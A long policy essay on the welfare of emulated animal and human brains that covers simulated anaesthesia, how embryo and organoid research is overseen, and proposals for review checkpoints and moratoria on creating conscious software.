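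A planner who is 90 per cent confident that the sedation works can count on a tenfold reduction in risk. Cutting a run from ten simulated minutes to one gives the same reduction without relying on confidence in the model. Sedation is worth adding to short runs, but it is a poor reason to allow longer ones.

A very crude model may be impossible to sedate properly, but it is also less likely to feel anything. The danger is a model that is accurate enough to feel but inaccurate in the receptors or circuits on which the sedation acts. For example, if midbrain accounts of consciousness are right, an emulation whose midbrain was still awake could feel despite slow waves in its cortex.

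Correct drug settings don't guarantee unconsciousness either. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, analysed scans of two macaques under propofol with electrodes in the thalamus. Stimulating the centromedian nucleus of the thalamus woke the animals while they were still receiving the drug, but stimulating another part of the thalamus did not. A test pulse could likewise wake an emulation whose settings still corresponded to a full dose of propofol.

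Improving the model could also undo the simulated anaesthesia. *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal* (2022) simulated the inhaled anaesthetic desflurane in a network of spiking neurons and tested whether adding the effects of acetylcholine would reverse it. A team that adds a missing arousal chemical to a sedated emulation should check the sedation again before doing anything else.

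### Requiring several signs at once

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a team could require several signs of unconsciousness together, such as a simple response to a pulse, weakened feedback and activity that closely follows the wiring. *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* (2020) similarly combined several measures of brain waves and tested the combination on 40 patients whom the researchers had repeatedly asked to squeeze a hand.

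In the ketamine simulation, the model's simple response to a pulse wrongly suggested unconsciousness. But its activity did not follow its wiring more closely, whereas under simulated propofol it did. A team that required both signs before treating the model as unconscious would have avoided this mistake.

Combining signs of awareness gives more protection if they fail independently. Suppose each of three signs misses one in five cases of awareness. If their failures are independent, all three miss together in 0.2³ of cases, or 0.8 per cent. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a fault in the model that makes all of them miss awareness. The chance of missing it then rises to about 11 per cent, and adding a fourth sign would barely reduce it. Signs computed from the same emulation will often share such faults.

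A badly copied brain might show slow waves because it is damaged, and the team could mistake them for successful sedation. *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness* (2022) starts from the observation that anaesthesia and brain injury have similar effects on brain activity despite their different causes. Changing the dose of the simulated drug helps to tell the two apart, since waves caused by damage need not strengthen and weaken with the dose the way anaesthetic slow waves do in a living animal.

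The signs also need testing on animals that were not used to find them. In *Wakefulness can be distinguished from general anesthesia and sleep in flies*, Leung, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) tried more than 7,700 ways of summarising a brain signal. They selected the measures that separated waking from anaesthesia in the 13 flies Cohen and colleagues had used, then applied them to 49 others. Only 47 of the measures worked in every new group of flies. Well-known measures of complexity and brain-wave power failed, although many still shifted in a consistent direction.

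Most of the 47 measures were of autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles its own recent past. Autocorrelation fades faster in anaesthetised and sleeping flies than in waking ones. Luppi and colleagues found a similar loss under anaesthesia in humans, macaques, marmosets, mice and worms, and stimulating the thalamus reversed this loss in the macaques as it woke them. Autocorrelation therefore seems to follow the animal's state and not just the presence of the drug, which makes it one of the better signs to include.

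A team can lower the risk further by starting with the emulated brain almost silent and lightening the simulated anaesthesia only as far as each test requires. Anaesthesia this deep can kill a living mouse by stopping its breathing or its heart, but an emulated brain without a simulated body has neither. At the deepest levels, the team would have no living animal for comparison, so it could check little more than whether the program runs correctly.

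## How embryo and brain organoid research is overseen

A team that shortens its runs and sedates its emulations is still judging its own work, whereas researchers who study human embryos or brain organoids often answer to people outside the laboratory. Oversight for emulations could copy parts of either system. Britain has had a fixed limit in days on embryo research since 1990. Organoid research has general principles and some case-by-case review, but no fixed limit.

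### The 14-day limit

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978, scientists wanted to study the embryos that IVF patients did not use. The British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In 1984 the committee recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A US government advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979, but the limit never became American law.

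The Warnock committee considered a limit based on pain. If an embryo's treatment matters only once it can suffer, the limit could be set when the nervous system starts to form. The committee put that at 22 or 23 days, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, starts to close. Supporters of this approach suggested subtracting a few days to be safe. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when it thought early neural development began.

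The committee chose a marker of individuality instead. At about 15 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and sets the axis along which the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people doubt that it is a single individual yet. A 14-day limit stops research just before the streak appears.

Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She admitted that the exact number was arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. An inspector can check the dates in a laboratory's records without deciding what an embryo is or whether it matters morally.

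Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each research project but cannot license work on an embryo that has a primitive streak. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, even if it has not, not counting any time the embryo was frozen. Breaking the limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

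According to Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, the 14-day limit on embryo research applies in most countries, including the United States, Japan and China. In the United States it is a scientific guideline, not a law.

### Pressure to extend the limit

For its first 25 years the limit barely constrained researchers, because embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University kept some alive for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments to stay within the limit. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* credits two papers from that year with first raising the possibility of going past it.

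Scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of embryo development, and studying them could help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit to 28 days. The HFEA recommended the same change for Britain in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. An international group of experts has since proposed a plan for moving to a 28-day limit.

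Briefly's *Human embryo research* describes a proposal to set the new limit at the closure of the neural tube, which researchers can see along the embryo's back. Supporters argue that the stages they want to study come before neurons and sensations arise. The Warnock committee had considered basing a limit on pain and setting it at the start of neural tube formation, the process that ends with this closure. Adopting the new marker would change the reason for the limit as well as its length, because day 28 is unrelated to twinning.

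Critics can reply that if regulators raise the limit from 14 to 28 days because it gets in the way, the public has little reason to believe they will keep to the new one. A 28-day limit would also put Britain out of step with most other countries. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, worries instead that the country will fall behind if its rules don't keep pace with the science (BioNews, *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*). The council has been reviewing the limit and asked members of the public to consider different ways of governing the research (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Public dialogue*). Britain's legal limit was still 14 days in 2026.

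Counting days works less well for embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells. A model has no day of fertilisation to count from and can skip early stages. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel grew models that resembled 14-day-old embryos after eight days in culture.

### The ISSCR's review categories

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional association, publishes guidelines for research on embryos, embryo models and organoids. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, but universities, funders and journals can require researchers to follow them. The 2021 edition sorts research into three categories, two of which have subcategories.

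| Category | What researchers must do | Examples from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond normal laboratory rules | Most organoids grown in a dish |
| 1B | Report the work to a specialised committee, which normally need not review it | Embryo models that lack the supporting tissues, such as those that form the placenta |
| 2 | Get a specialised committee's approval first | Research on human embryos; more complete embryo models |
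| 3A | Not do it for now, because it is unsafe or raises unresolved issues | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo |
| 3B | Not do it, because it lacks a good scientific reason or is widely considered unethical | Reproductive cloning; placing an embryo model in a uterus |

Until 2021 the ISSCR also listed growing embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity. The 2021 revision took it off the list, but asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions first. If there was broad public support and local law permitted the research, a specialised committee could then decide whether a particular project needed more than 14 days. The society did not propose a new limit.

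A further revision in 2025 abolished the distinction between more and less complete embryo models, so the two rows of the table that depend on it are out of date. Every three-dimensional model now needs a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. Researchers may not grow a model to the point where it could survive as a baby. Short of that distant limit, each project has its own endpoint, which is more flexible than a single number for all projects but harder for outsiders to check.

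The 2025 revision kept the ISSCR's 2021 position on organoids. The society had found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids that would justify specialised review. It warned researchers to watch for new ethical issues as they grow organoids for longer or join several together.

### Organoid oversight since 2021

The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) came to a similar conclusion. A committee of US scientists, lawyers and ethicists judged it extremely unlikely that organoids would be conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future. The committee saw no need for extra oversight unless organoids became "significantly more complex", but did not specify how complex. It also doubted that anyone could tell whether an organoid was conscious or in pain, because most tests rely on an animal's behaviour, and it did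 not think that recordings of an organoid's activity could settle the matter.

The committee could not make recommendations because its sponsors, the US National Institutes of Health and the Dana Foundation, a charity that funds neuroscience, had asked only for findings. Still, some of the findings read like suggestions. The committee noted that other fields sort research into work that can go ahead under existing rules, work that needs closer review and work that nobody should do yet. It listed possible safeguards for more advanced projects, such as a pilot study followed by a fresh evaluation. It also pointed out that no national body in the United States was responsible for reviewing emerging science of this kind.

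Binding rules do apply when researchers put human tissue into an animal. In the United States, a committee at the researchers' institution must approve the experiment, and veterinarians monitor the animals. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, so these requirements apply to them mainly as conditions of federal funding. The National Academies committee considered this system well developed but warned that some institutional committees might lack experts on neural transplants or on how animals behave afterward.

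In November 2025, Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who works with organoids, and the legal scholar Henry Greely convened a meeting of seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers at Asilomar in California. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes what they agreed. They wanted oversight to be international, adaptable and open to patients, with funding committed for five to ten years. They also wanted somebody to monitor the whole field continuously, because university boards review only one project at a time and professional societies update their guidelines too slowly. Funders and journals could require proof of ethics review.

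The meeting set no limits. The ethicists present recognised that rigid prohibitions based on speculation could stifle valuable work, and the organisers planned to spend two or three years producing a first set of guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. The Dana Foundation compares the meeting with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but Asilomar was more specific. Participants there matched types of experiment to levels of physical containment and agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments, and the US government issued guidelines the following year. Almost a year after the 2025 meeting, *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) still described turning the meeting's principles into practical guidance as the foundation's next step.

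In Britain, no regulator is clearly responsible for organoids in a dish, because the Human Tissue Act does not cover material that scientists make from human cells outside the body. As an example of how little supervision there can be, Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* describes a Swiss company, FinalSpark, that rents out remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to say what they are using them for.

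The council nevertheless considered a new law "premature", because current organoids lack the complexity that might suggest sentience. It recommended that institutions keep records of their organoid research and that experts write shared guidance. It also wanted a framework for recognising models that might be sentient. Such models could then need an additional, mandatory ethics review. Relevant factors might include the model's complexity, whether it is connected to a computer or an animal, and whether the researchers are trying to reproduce pain responses.

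On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance to write guidance on neural organoid research. The alliance's members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the government unit that regulates animal experiments. According to the council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the guidance is likely to address consent, animal welfare and how to define sentience in an organoid. It will describe best practice but will not be legally binding.

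| System | What it requires | What it only recommends or suggests |
|---|---|---|
| British embryo law | A licence, and an end to research by day 14 | — |
| ISSCR guidelines | Committee approval and bans, but only where an institution, funder or journal enforces them | Public discussion before anyone grows embryos past 14 days |
| US rules on funded animal research | Approval by an institutional committee and veterinary care | — |
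| National Academies committee | Nothing | Possible safeguards, such as pilot studies and closer monitoring |
| Asilomar meeting | Nothing | Continuous monitoring, guidelines, and proof of ethics review |
| British organoid alliance | Nothing | Best practice guidance, not yet written |

### The mice with human-derived cortex

Thirteen days after the Asilomar report appeared, Pașca's team published an experiment that tested these arrangements. Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, so in earlier transplants the mouse cells had made most of their connections before the human cells were ready. The National Academies committee had listed this mismatch as one reason transplanted human cells might contribute little to an animal's brain.

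To get round this, the Stanford team removed the competition by deleting a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and hippocampus, according to Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. Soon after birth, each received four human organoids of about 100,000 neurons each. Within a few months these had grown to roughly four million neurons and sent fibres as far as the spinal cord. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) puts the loss of mouse neurons at about 14 million, so the human cells replaced fewer than a third of them.

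The mice moved fairly normally. Those with human tissue did better on memory tests than those with an empty space, according to Pașca. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that the researchers then deprived some of the mice of oxygen to study the kind of injury that can cause cerebral palsy. Afterwards the mice with human cells had trouble walking, whereas ordinary mice usually tolerate low oxygen well.

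It isn't clear how much the human tissue does in the mouse. Simon Schäfer, who works on organoids in Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the team documented the connections well but did not show that the graft functions as part of the mouse's brain. The graft's activity still resembled that of developing tissue. Moritz Helmstaedter doubts that anyone can yet say whether the hybrid reproduces properties of the human brain or only looks similar.

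The project had more review than the rules required. The ISSCR guidelines call for additional expert review and continued monitoring when researchers transplant human cells into animals after birth. The team also sought advice on bioethics before starting and set up an external committee that included patient representatives. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, served unpaid on an external ethics board.

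The team also set a stopping point, ending the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection in the mouse's brain that some researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. This is probably the link between the thalamus and cortex, which develops in human fetuses at around that age. Farahany agreed with the decision but told NPR that the line raises the question of whether an animal on its way to becoming conscious already has interests that count.

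### Sentience as a moving target

Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, argues that reviewers should not treat the sentience of these mice as a fixed property of their species. The researchers stopped most of the cortex from developing and then let immature human tissue grow in its place, so an animal's capacity to suffer might change from month to month. He says a mouse might come to suffer more, might suffer as much as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, or might have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

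In all three cases, an observer who relies on normal mouse behaviour could underestimate the harm. The mice drew back from heat and touch much as ordinary mice do, but a withdrawal reflex is weak evidence of how bad the pain feels. Lavazza also cites a paper in which Farahany and Anil Seth note that mice with human tissue spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either comparison group. Researchers usually read that as a possible sign of anxiety.

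He therefore wants reviewers to reassess welfare repeatedly and apply more cautious stopping criteria as the graft matures. Farahany and Seth add that the checks should happen at intervals fixed in advance, and that a committee should have the power to change, pause or end the study. Lavazza would also count the harm involved in making the animals. The team gave the animals extra food, anaesthesia and pain relief, but culled most of the littermates with an intact cortex to keep them from competing for resources.

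Even if an immature graft changes the mouse's experience very little, the mouse has lost most of its cortex, and on midbrain accounts of consciousness it could suffer without one. Reviewers would still need to know whether its behaviour was a reliable guide to its suffering. Lavazza is right that a single approval at the start is not enough. But repeating the checks helps only if some of them stay reliable as the tissue grows, and nobody has shown which ones do.

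### How well the systems have worked

The 14-day limit probably helped to win public trust in embryo research. In February 1985, British MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, and it failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. In April 1990, they voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days under licence. Hard campaigning by scientists and patient groups between the votes also helped, as did the prospect that doctors would soon use embryo research to help families avoid serious inherited diseases. The limit let MPs support these benefits without approving unlimited experiments. It didn't persuade people who think an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation, and three members of Warnock's committee had opposed all research on embryos.

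The two teams that came close to the limit in 2016 stopped. The British law was still in force ten years later, but the ISSCR's version lasted only five years after those experiments. This is a good argument for putting a limit into law, because scientists who want to change it must then persuade a parliament and not just their colleagues. For the same reason, the proposed move to 28 days is not in itself a sign of failure. The regulator recommended the change openly, supporters have offered a new biological marker, and the old limit applies until Parliament votes.

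Organoid research has no such limit, and none of the bodies that have examined the research since 2021 has agreed on a sign that should halt work. The Nuffield Council found no consensus on any anatomical or functional hallmark of sentience, and the British alliance has only begun to discuss how to define the word. Melloni and Dehaene's framework offers a way to look for consciousness but doesn't provide an agreed point at which to stop.

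Experts disagree about how urgent this is. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the geneticist Alysson Muotri thinks organoids may already be conscious in their own way, while Greely is not yet worried. But Greely adds that twenty carefully chosen organoids joined together could be about the size of a mouse brain, and he is nearly certain that mice feel pain. In Zimmer (2025), the bioethicist Insoo Hyun worries that large arrays of organoids built for computing might gain some features of a brain without anyone intending it.

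The Nuffield Council mentions scholars' proposals for firmer rules, which would bring organoids under the laws on animal research or regulate them by the stage of fetal development they resemble. The Stanford team did something close to the second when it stopped at six months. Like Warnock, the team chose an age that anyone can check, just before a biological marker that people have reasons to care about. A fixed age is a crude measure, since tissue in a mouse may not mature as it would in a fetus, but a committee can enforce it without first settling what consciousness is.

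That stopping point does not bind other laboratories, however. Another laboratory could let the same tissue grow for a year without breaking any limit set by a body that oversees organoid research, provided its own animal committee agreed. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who was not involved in the study, told NPR she was concerned about what would happen if researchers used the technique in larger, longer-lived animals.

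## Setting review checkpoints for emulation research

Emulation research has no equivalent of the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. Nobody can say when an emulated brain might begin to feel, so planners would have to tie review checkpoints to steps a team takes, such as connecting a model to a body or starting work on a mammal. Animal research law in the EU, Britain and the United States requires no such checkpoints. The main published proposals differ on whether anyone should build conscious software.

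### What a checkpoint must specify

A checkpoint is useful only if people can agree on whether a project has reached it and whether it has passed. The team should therefore put five things in writing before it starts:

1. The trigger, which should be an event the team can see coming. "Before switching on learning in a fly model that controls a body" works. "When the model may be sentient" doesn't, because honest people could disagree about whether it had happened.
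2. The evidence the team must show, including the results that would count as failure. A team can't fail a requirement to "consider sentience".
3. The reviewers, how many of them come from outside the institution, and who appoints and pays them.
4. The decisions open to them. Besides approving or refusing the work, reviewers might allow a limited number of simulated hours, ask for another experiment, order the team to store the model without running it, or forbid it to publish the files. If they cannot agree, the work stays stopped.
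5. The date on which the rule itself comes up for review.

Whoever pays reviewers may influence them. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, suggest that an auditor could serve several competing companies so that it does not depend on any one of them.

The review date matters because pressure to change a limit grows once the limit starts to restrict research, as happened with embryo research after 2016. Fixed review dates, perhaps every two years, would allow the rule to be updated as the science advances. The rule should also bar changes to a checkpoint while a project is waiting to pass it.

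### Comparing triggers

| Trigger | How well it tracks sentience | How easily outsiders can check it | How a team could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Fairly well for a faithful copy of a whole brain | Easily, from the origin of the data | Call the model an average, not a copy |
| Neuron count | Poorly, except across very large differences | Easily, from the model's files | Merge neurons or stay just below the limit |
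| Features named by theories | Well, if the theory is right | With difficulty, because experts must inspect the model | Describe the feature differently |
| Closed loop with a body | Weakly on its own | Easily | Replay recorded signals instead |
| Learning | Moderately | Easily, by checking whether connections change | Retrain the model between runs |
| Total subjective time | Not at all, but it limits the possible harm | Easily, if the software keeps the log | Split the work between teams |
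| Number of copies | Not at all, but it limits the possible harm | Hardly, once files leave the laboratory | Run copies on other people's computers |

Species is the most useful single trigger for a review because it draws on what biologists know about the living animal. The trigger should cover models built from averages as well as copies of one individual. The mouse cortex that researchers simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*, but it does not copy any particular mouse. If the rule applied only to copies of individual animals, teams could keep adding detail to such a model without ever reaching a checkpoint.

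Neuron count is easy to check but often misleading as a trigger for review. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a 2021 model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times more slowly than a real cerebellum. Requiring review at a million neurons would cover that model, even though people born without a cerebellum are conscious. Under the same threshold, teams could emulate flies and zebrafish larvae without review.

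Features named by theories of consciousness come closest to what matters, but reviewers would have to agree on what the theories imply. For example, a piece of visual cortex joined to its thalamus meets the criteria of one version of recurrent processing theory but not another. Learning is much easier to define in software than these features. A team could pause a run, update the connections and restart, so the trigger for review should cover any lasting change that results from the model's own activity.

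Limits on subjective time and copies are a backstop in case the other triggers fail to prompt a needed review. Suppose a team must return to its reviewers after 1,000 simulated hours, added up across all copies. One simulated fly running in real time would reach that limit in about six weeks. At 19 times real time, the speed the fly model reached on Intel's chips, it would take 53 hours, and a hundred copies at that speed would take about half an hour.

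A fictional case in Bradley and Saad illustrates the risk of having no backstop. A company builds Emma, a human emulation, by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjusting the result by trial and error. By the time Emma passes the intelligence benchmarks that trigger safety rules, she has undergone the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, some of it resembling dreaming or psychosis. Intelligence was the wrong trigger for protecting her because she was probably able to suffer long before she could do useful work.

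### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below is an illustration, and no one has adopted it as a standard. It assumes that a project emulates fly brains, then larval fish brains, and then assembles an emulated mouse brain from its parts.

| Before the team... | It must show | A result that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a fly model both a body and the ability to learn | Correct predictions about living flies that nobody used to tune the model; automatic stops that catch deliberate faults | A network with shuffled wiring predicts almost as well |
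| Runs its first vertebrate, a larval zebrafish | A question that flies cannot answer; an explanation of the fly model's main faults; recordings from larvae kept aside for checking | The team cannot say why the fly model failed where it did |
| Joins mouse cortex to thalamus, or runs a mouse midbrain | A match between each part and living tissue that has lost the same inputs; limits on the errors in the connections; a tested simulated anaesthetic | The likely errors are large enough to cause runaway activity |
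| Runs a model built from one person's neurons | Consent to that use; results from the mouse; long-term funding; a way for the emulation to ask to stop | Nobody has authority to decide on the emulation's behalf |

A fly model with fixed connections can already move a body, so the first checkpoint comes when the model could also learn from harm. Much of the evidence for this checkpoint can come from artificial data. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a Brain Emulation Challenge, in which organisers generate synthetic brains with a known structure and score other researchers' attempts to reconstruct them. A team that does badly on a synthetic brain should not run a fly model that learns. An institution's own committee could handle this review if it included an insect neuroscientist and a programmer. The committee should also decide whether the team may publish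 the trained model, since hobbyists could be running it within days.

From the zebrafish stage onwards, most reviewers should come from outside the institution, because by then the team will have spent years on its software and will want to see it work on a vertebrate. The reviewers' main task is to find out whether the fly work taught the team anything, since the welfare case for starting with flies depends on that.

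The cortex and thalamus need a numerical limit on the errors in their connections. In the simple loop described earlier, which has a strength of 0.9 in a healthy mouse, if neither connection is too strong by more than a fraction e, then

loop strength ≤ 0.9 × (1 + e)²

With errors of at most 2 per cent, the loop strength stays below 0.94 and activity settles at no more than about 16 times the input, compared with 10 times in the healthy mouse. That copy would be too active but stable, and the team could correct it under simulated anaesthesia. The actual limit on errors would have to come from measurements on mice. If nobody can measure the connections that precisely, the reviewers should know before the team joins the parts.

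This checkpoint also covers the midbrain, because covering only the cortex would mean assuming that cortical theories of consciousness are right. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch similarly proposes treating an organoid as a candidate for sentience if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

Researchers may reach the human checkpoint sooner than its place in the sequence suggests. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. Anyone can try to build a model from it. A fragment of that size may need only a brief review, but someone who agrees to research on removed tissue has not necessarily agreed to let strangers run a copy of it. Consent for a larger model should cover who may run, pause, copy and delete it, and what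 happens if the donor later objects.

### Where published proposals disagree

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that such machines could eventually outnumber people, that creating them might be irreversible, and that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness and suffering. Under his plan, researchers would study artificial suffering in the meantime, and their findings could end the ban early or extend it.

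Metzinger also lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must have negative value for it, and it must be unable to recognise them as representations that its own mind produces, so that it cannot distance itself from them. Removing any one condition would prevent suffering. He draws his red line at deliberately creating a conscious self, however simple, and thinks such a self depends on experiencing oneself as located in a body. That supports putting a checkpoint before a closed loop.

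The conditions are less useful to an emulation team than to engineers who design AI from scratch. If a living mouse meets all four, a faithful copy does too (assuming software can be conscious). The team could remove one only by making the copy less faithful, most practically by leaving out the pain signals. The word "knowingly" is another weakness, because a team that avoids asking whether its model could feel might escape the ban.

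*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) describes Metzinger's argument as a warning about human-like suffering and objects that it rests on a category error. But Metzinger says machines might suffer in ways that people could neither imagine nor detect, so his argument does not depend on their suffering resembling ours.

Butlin and Lappas reject the ban because engineers could learn from research how to avoid building conscious systems and how to test for them. They also warn that a ban would not prevent accidents. For example, an AI design called Perceiver turned out to contain some elements of a global workspace that its designers had not intended. The argument about accidents is weaker for emulations, since researchers who copy a mouse brain do so deliberately.

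Their own principles are still strict. In the present phase, the principles would allow an organisation to develop a conscious system only if doing so contributes significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing mistreatment, and only if it takes effective measures against suffering. An organisation should progress gradually, study each system before building the next, and consult outside experts on whether to continue. It should publish what it learns but withhold details that would let irresponsible people build conscious systems. It should also avoid overconfident claims in either direction. Conscium, a London company with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's work on these principles.

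Birch leaves more of the decision to the public. In his framework, experts say whether there is a realistic possibility that something is sentient. If there is, panels of ordinary citizens discuss which precautions would be proportionate. They ask whether each precaution is acceptable in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than necessary, and fits with how society treats similar risks.

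He adds a "run-ahead principle" for AI that might be sentient, under which regulation should go further than current technology alone would justify, to account for where the technology could credibly lead. This suits emulation because rules written in response to the first mouse emulation would come too late to stop people copying it. *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, similarly calls for governance in proportion to both present capabilities and plausible future ones, although its subject is AI that monitors or influences people's brains.

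Carboncopies is developing an ethics framework for brain emulation, partly because it saw AI developers address ethics only after deployment. The topics it lists are researchers' responsibilities over time, patients' access and informed consent, the technology's possible outcomes and its effects on society. None of them is specifically about the animals that teams would emulate first. Carboncopies considers a medical emulation of a person a failure if it behaves like the patient but experiences nothing. It therefore hopes to create emulations that have experiences, which Metzinger wants to ban.

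Metzinger's ban would stop a project to emulate a mouse for testing Alzheimer's drugs. Butlin and Lappas would also reject it, despite the medical benefit, unless it taught researchers a good deal about consciousness. Birch's panels could weigh the benefit to patients and might approve the work with limits. Birch's approach is better here. Society already lets scientists harm living mice for medical research under certain conditions, and it is hard to see why an emulated mouse, which may feel nothing, should have stronger protection than a living one, which almost certainly feels.

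They also disagree about whom to trust. Metzinger sat on a European Commission expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and reports that it removed long-term risks, including artificial suffering, from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists objected. He concludes that scientists must deal with the problem themselves. Butlin and Lappas want organisations to make public commitments, but they expect strong incentives to lead some organisations to break them and think legislation will probably be necessary. Bradley and Saad would delay systems that deserve moral consideration until developers know how to make them safe for people without mistreating the systems.

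### What the law covers in 2026

Animal research laws in the EU, Britain and the US cover neither software nor living flies. The EU's Directive 2010/63 and Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 apply to live vertebrates other than humans and to live cephalopods, such as octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act covers certain warm-blooded animals, and the separate conditions on federally funded research cover live vertebrates.

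The law covers the mouse that provides the data. A team that wants to record from the mouse's brain before scanning it will usually need a committee's approval, so someone outside the team will see the project early. But the committee's legal duty is to the living animal, so it doesn't have to ask what happens to the emulation.

The EU directive might encourage painful experiments on emulations. It requires researchers to replace live animals wherever a satisfactory method exists that doesn't use them, and an accurate mouse emulation would be such a method. If the emulation can suffer, an experiment that counts as a humane alternative could move the pain to a subject the law doesn't protect. Butlin and Lappas suggest applying the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement to AI systems that may be conscious, which would mean using the simplest system that can answer the research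 question.

Rules on human research have similar gaps. The main US regulations define a human subject as a living individual, so they protect neither an emulation nor a donor who has died. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect people from AI, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which began on 2 November 2026, shows what review a large brain-modelling project faces in practice. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that before recruiting anyone, the team was waiting for approval from an institutional review board,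 a type of board that protects human volunteers.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that researchers will check their model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with data they set aside, with other groups' data and with simpler models. A review aimed at accuracy is reasonable for now because the project is building a simulation, not an emulation. It will train an artificial network to predict brain scans instead of copying anyone's neurons and synapses.

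But the team also hopes that training a model to match very detailed recordings and behaviour will capture brain activity at a finer resolution than the recordings do. If that works, models could become more brain-like without an electron microscope scan of a brain, and a checkpoint that depended on such a scan would miss them. Stanford should therefore decide in advance which results would prompt a welfare review, such as the trained model reproducing the activity of particular pain circuits. It plans to make its models freely available to researchers worldwide, so the review would have to come before release.

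### Can anyone enforce a checkpoint?

The most obvious difficulty is the lack of a biological marker. Without one, critics can call any line arbitrary, and a line that looks arbitrary is easy to move. But the Warnock committee chose 14 days without first settling what an embryo is, and a checkpoint is less restrictive than the embryo limit because work can continue once reviewers are satisfied. A checkpoint set too early delays the project by some weeks, while an animal may already have suffered many times over if the checkpoint comes too late. This justifies early checkpoints, provided reviewers have to answer within a fixed time.

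Software is also far easier to move across borders than mice are. If one country required review, a team could send its files to another, and Metzinger's ban would need almost every government to take part. The best response is to control the few steps that are hard to move to another country. Funders can refuse to pay until a project has passed its checkpoint. Butlin and Lappas want investors and other funders to require adherence to their principles, which could start without new legislation. Public agencies can't do this alone, since private donors are paying for the Stanford project, but those donors could write the same condition into a contract.

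Journals already expect proof of ethical approval for animal experiments and could ask for it for emulations too, but this would affect only people who want to publish in them. Eon Systems launched its fly emulation without a paper, and hobbyists don't need one. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants journal editors to help write Britain's organoid guidance, and wants the guidance to define sentience for neural organoids "and similar models". That phrase could cover emulations, and adding them now would be easier than negotiating separate guidance later.

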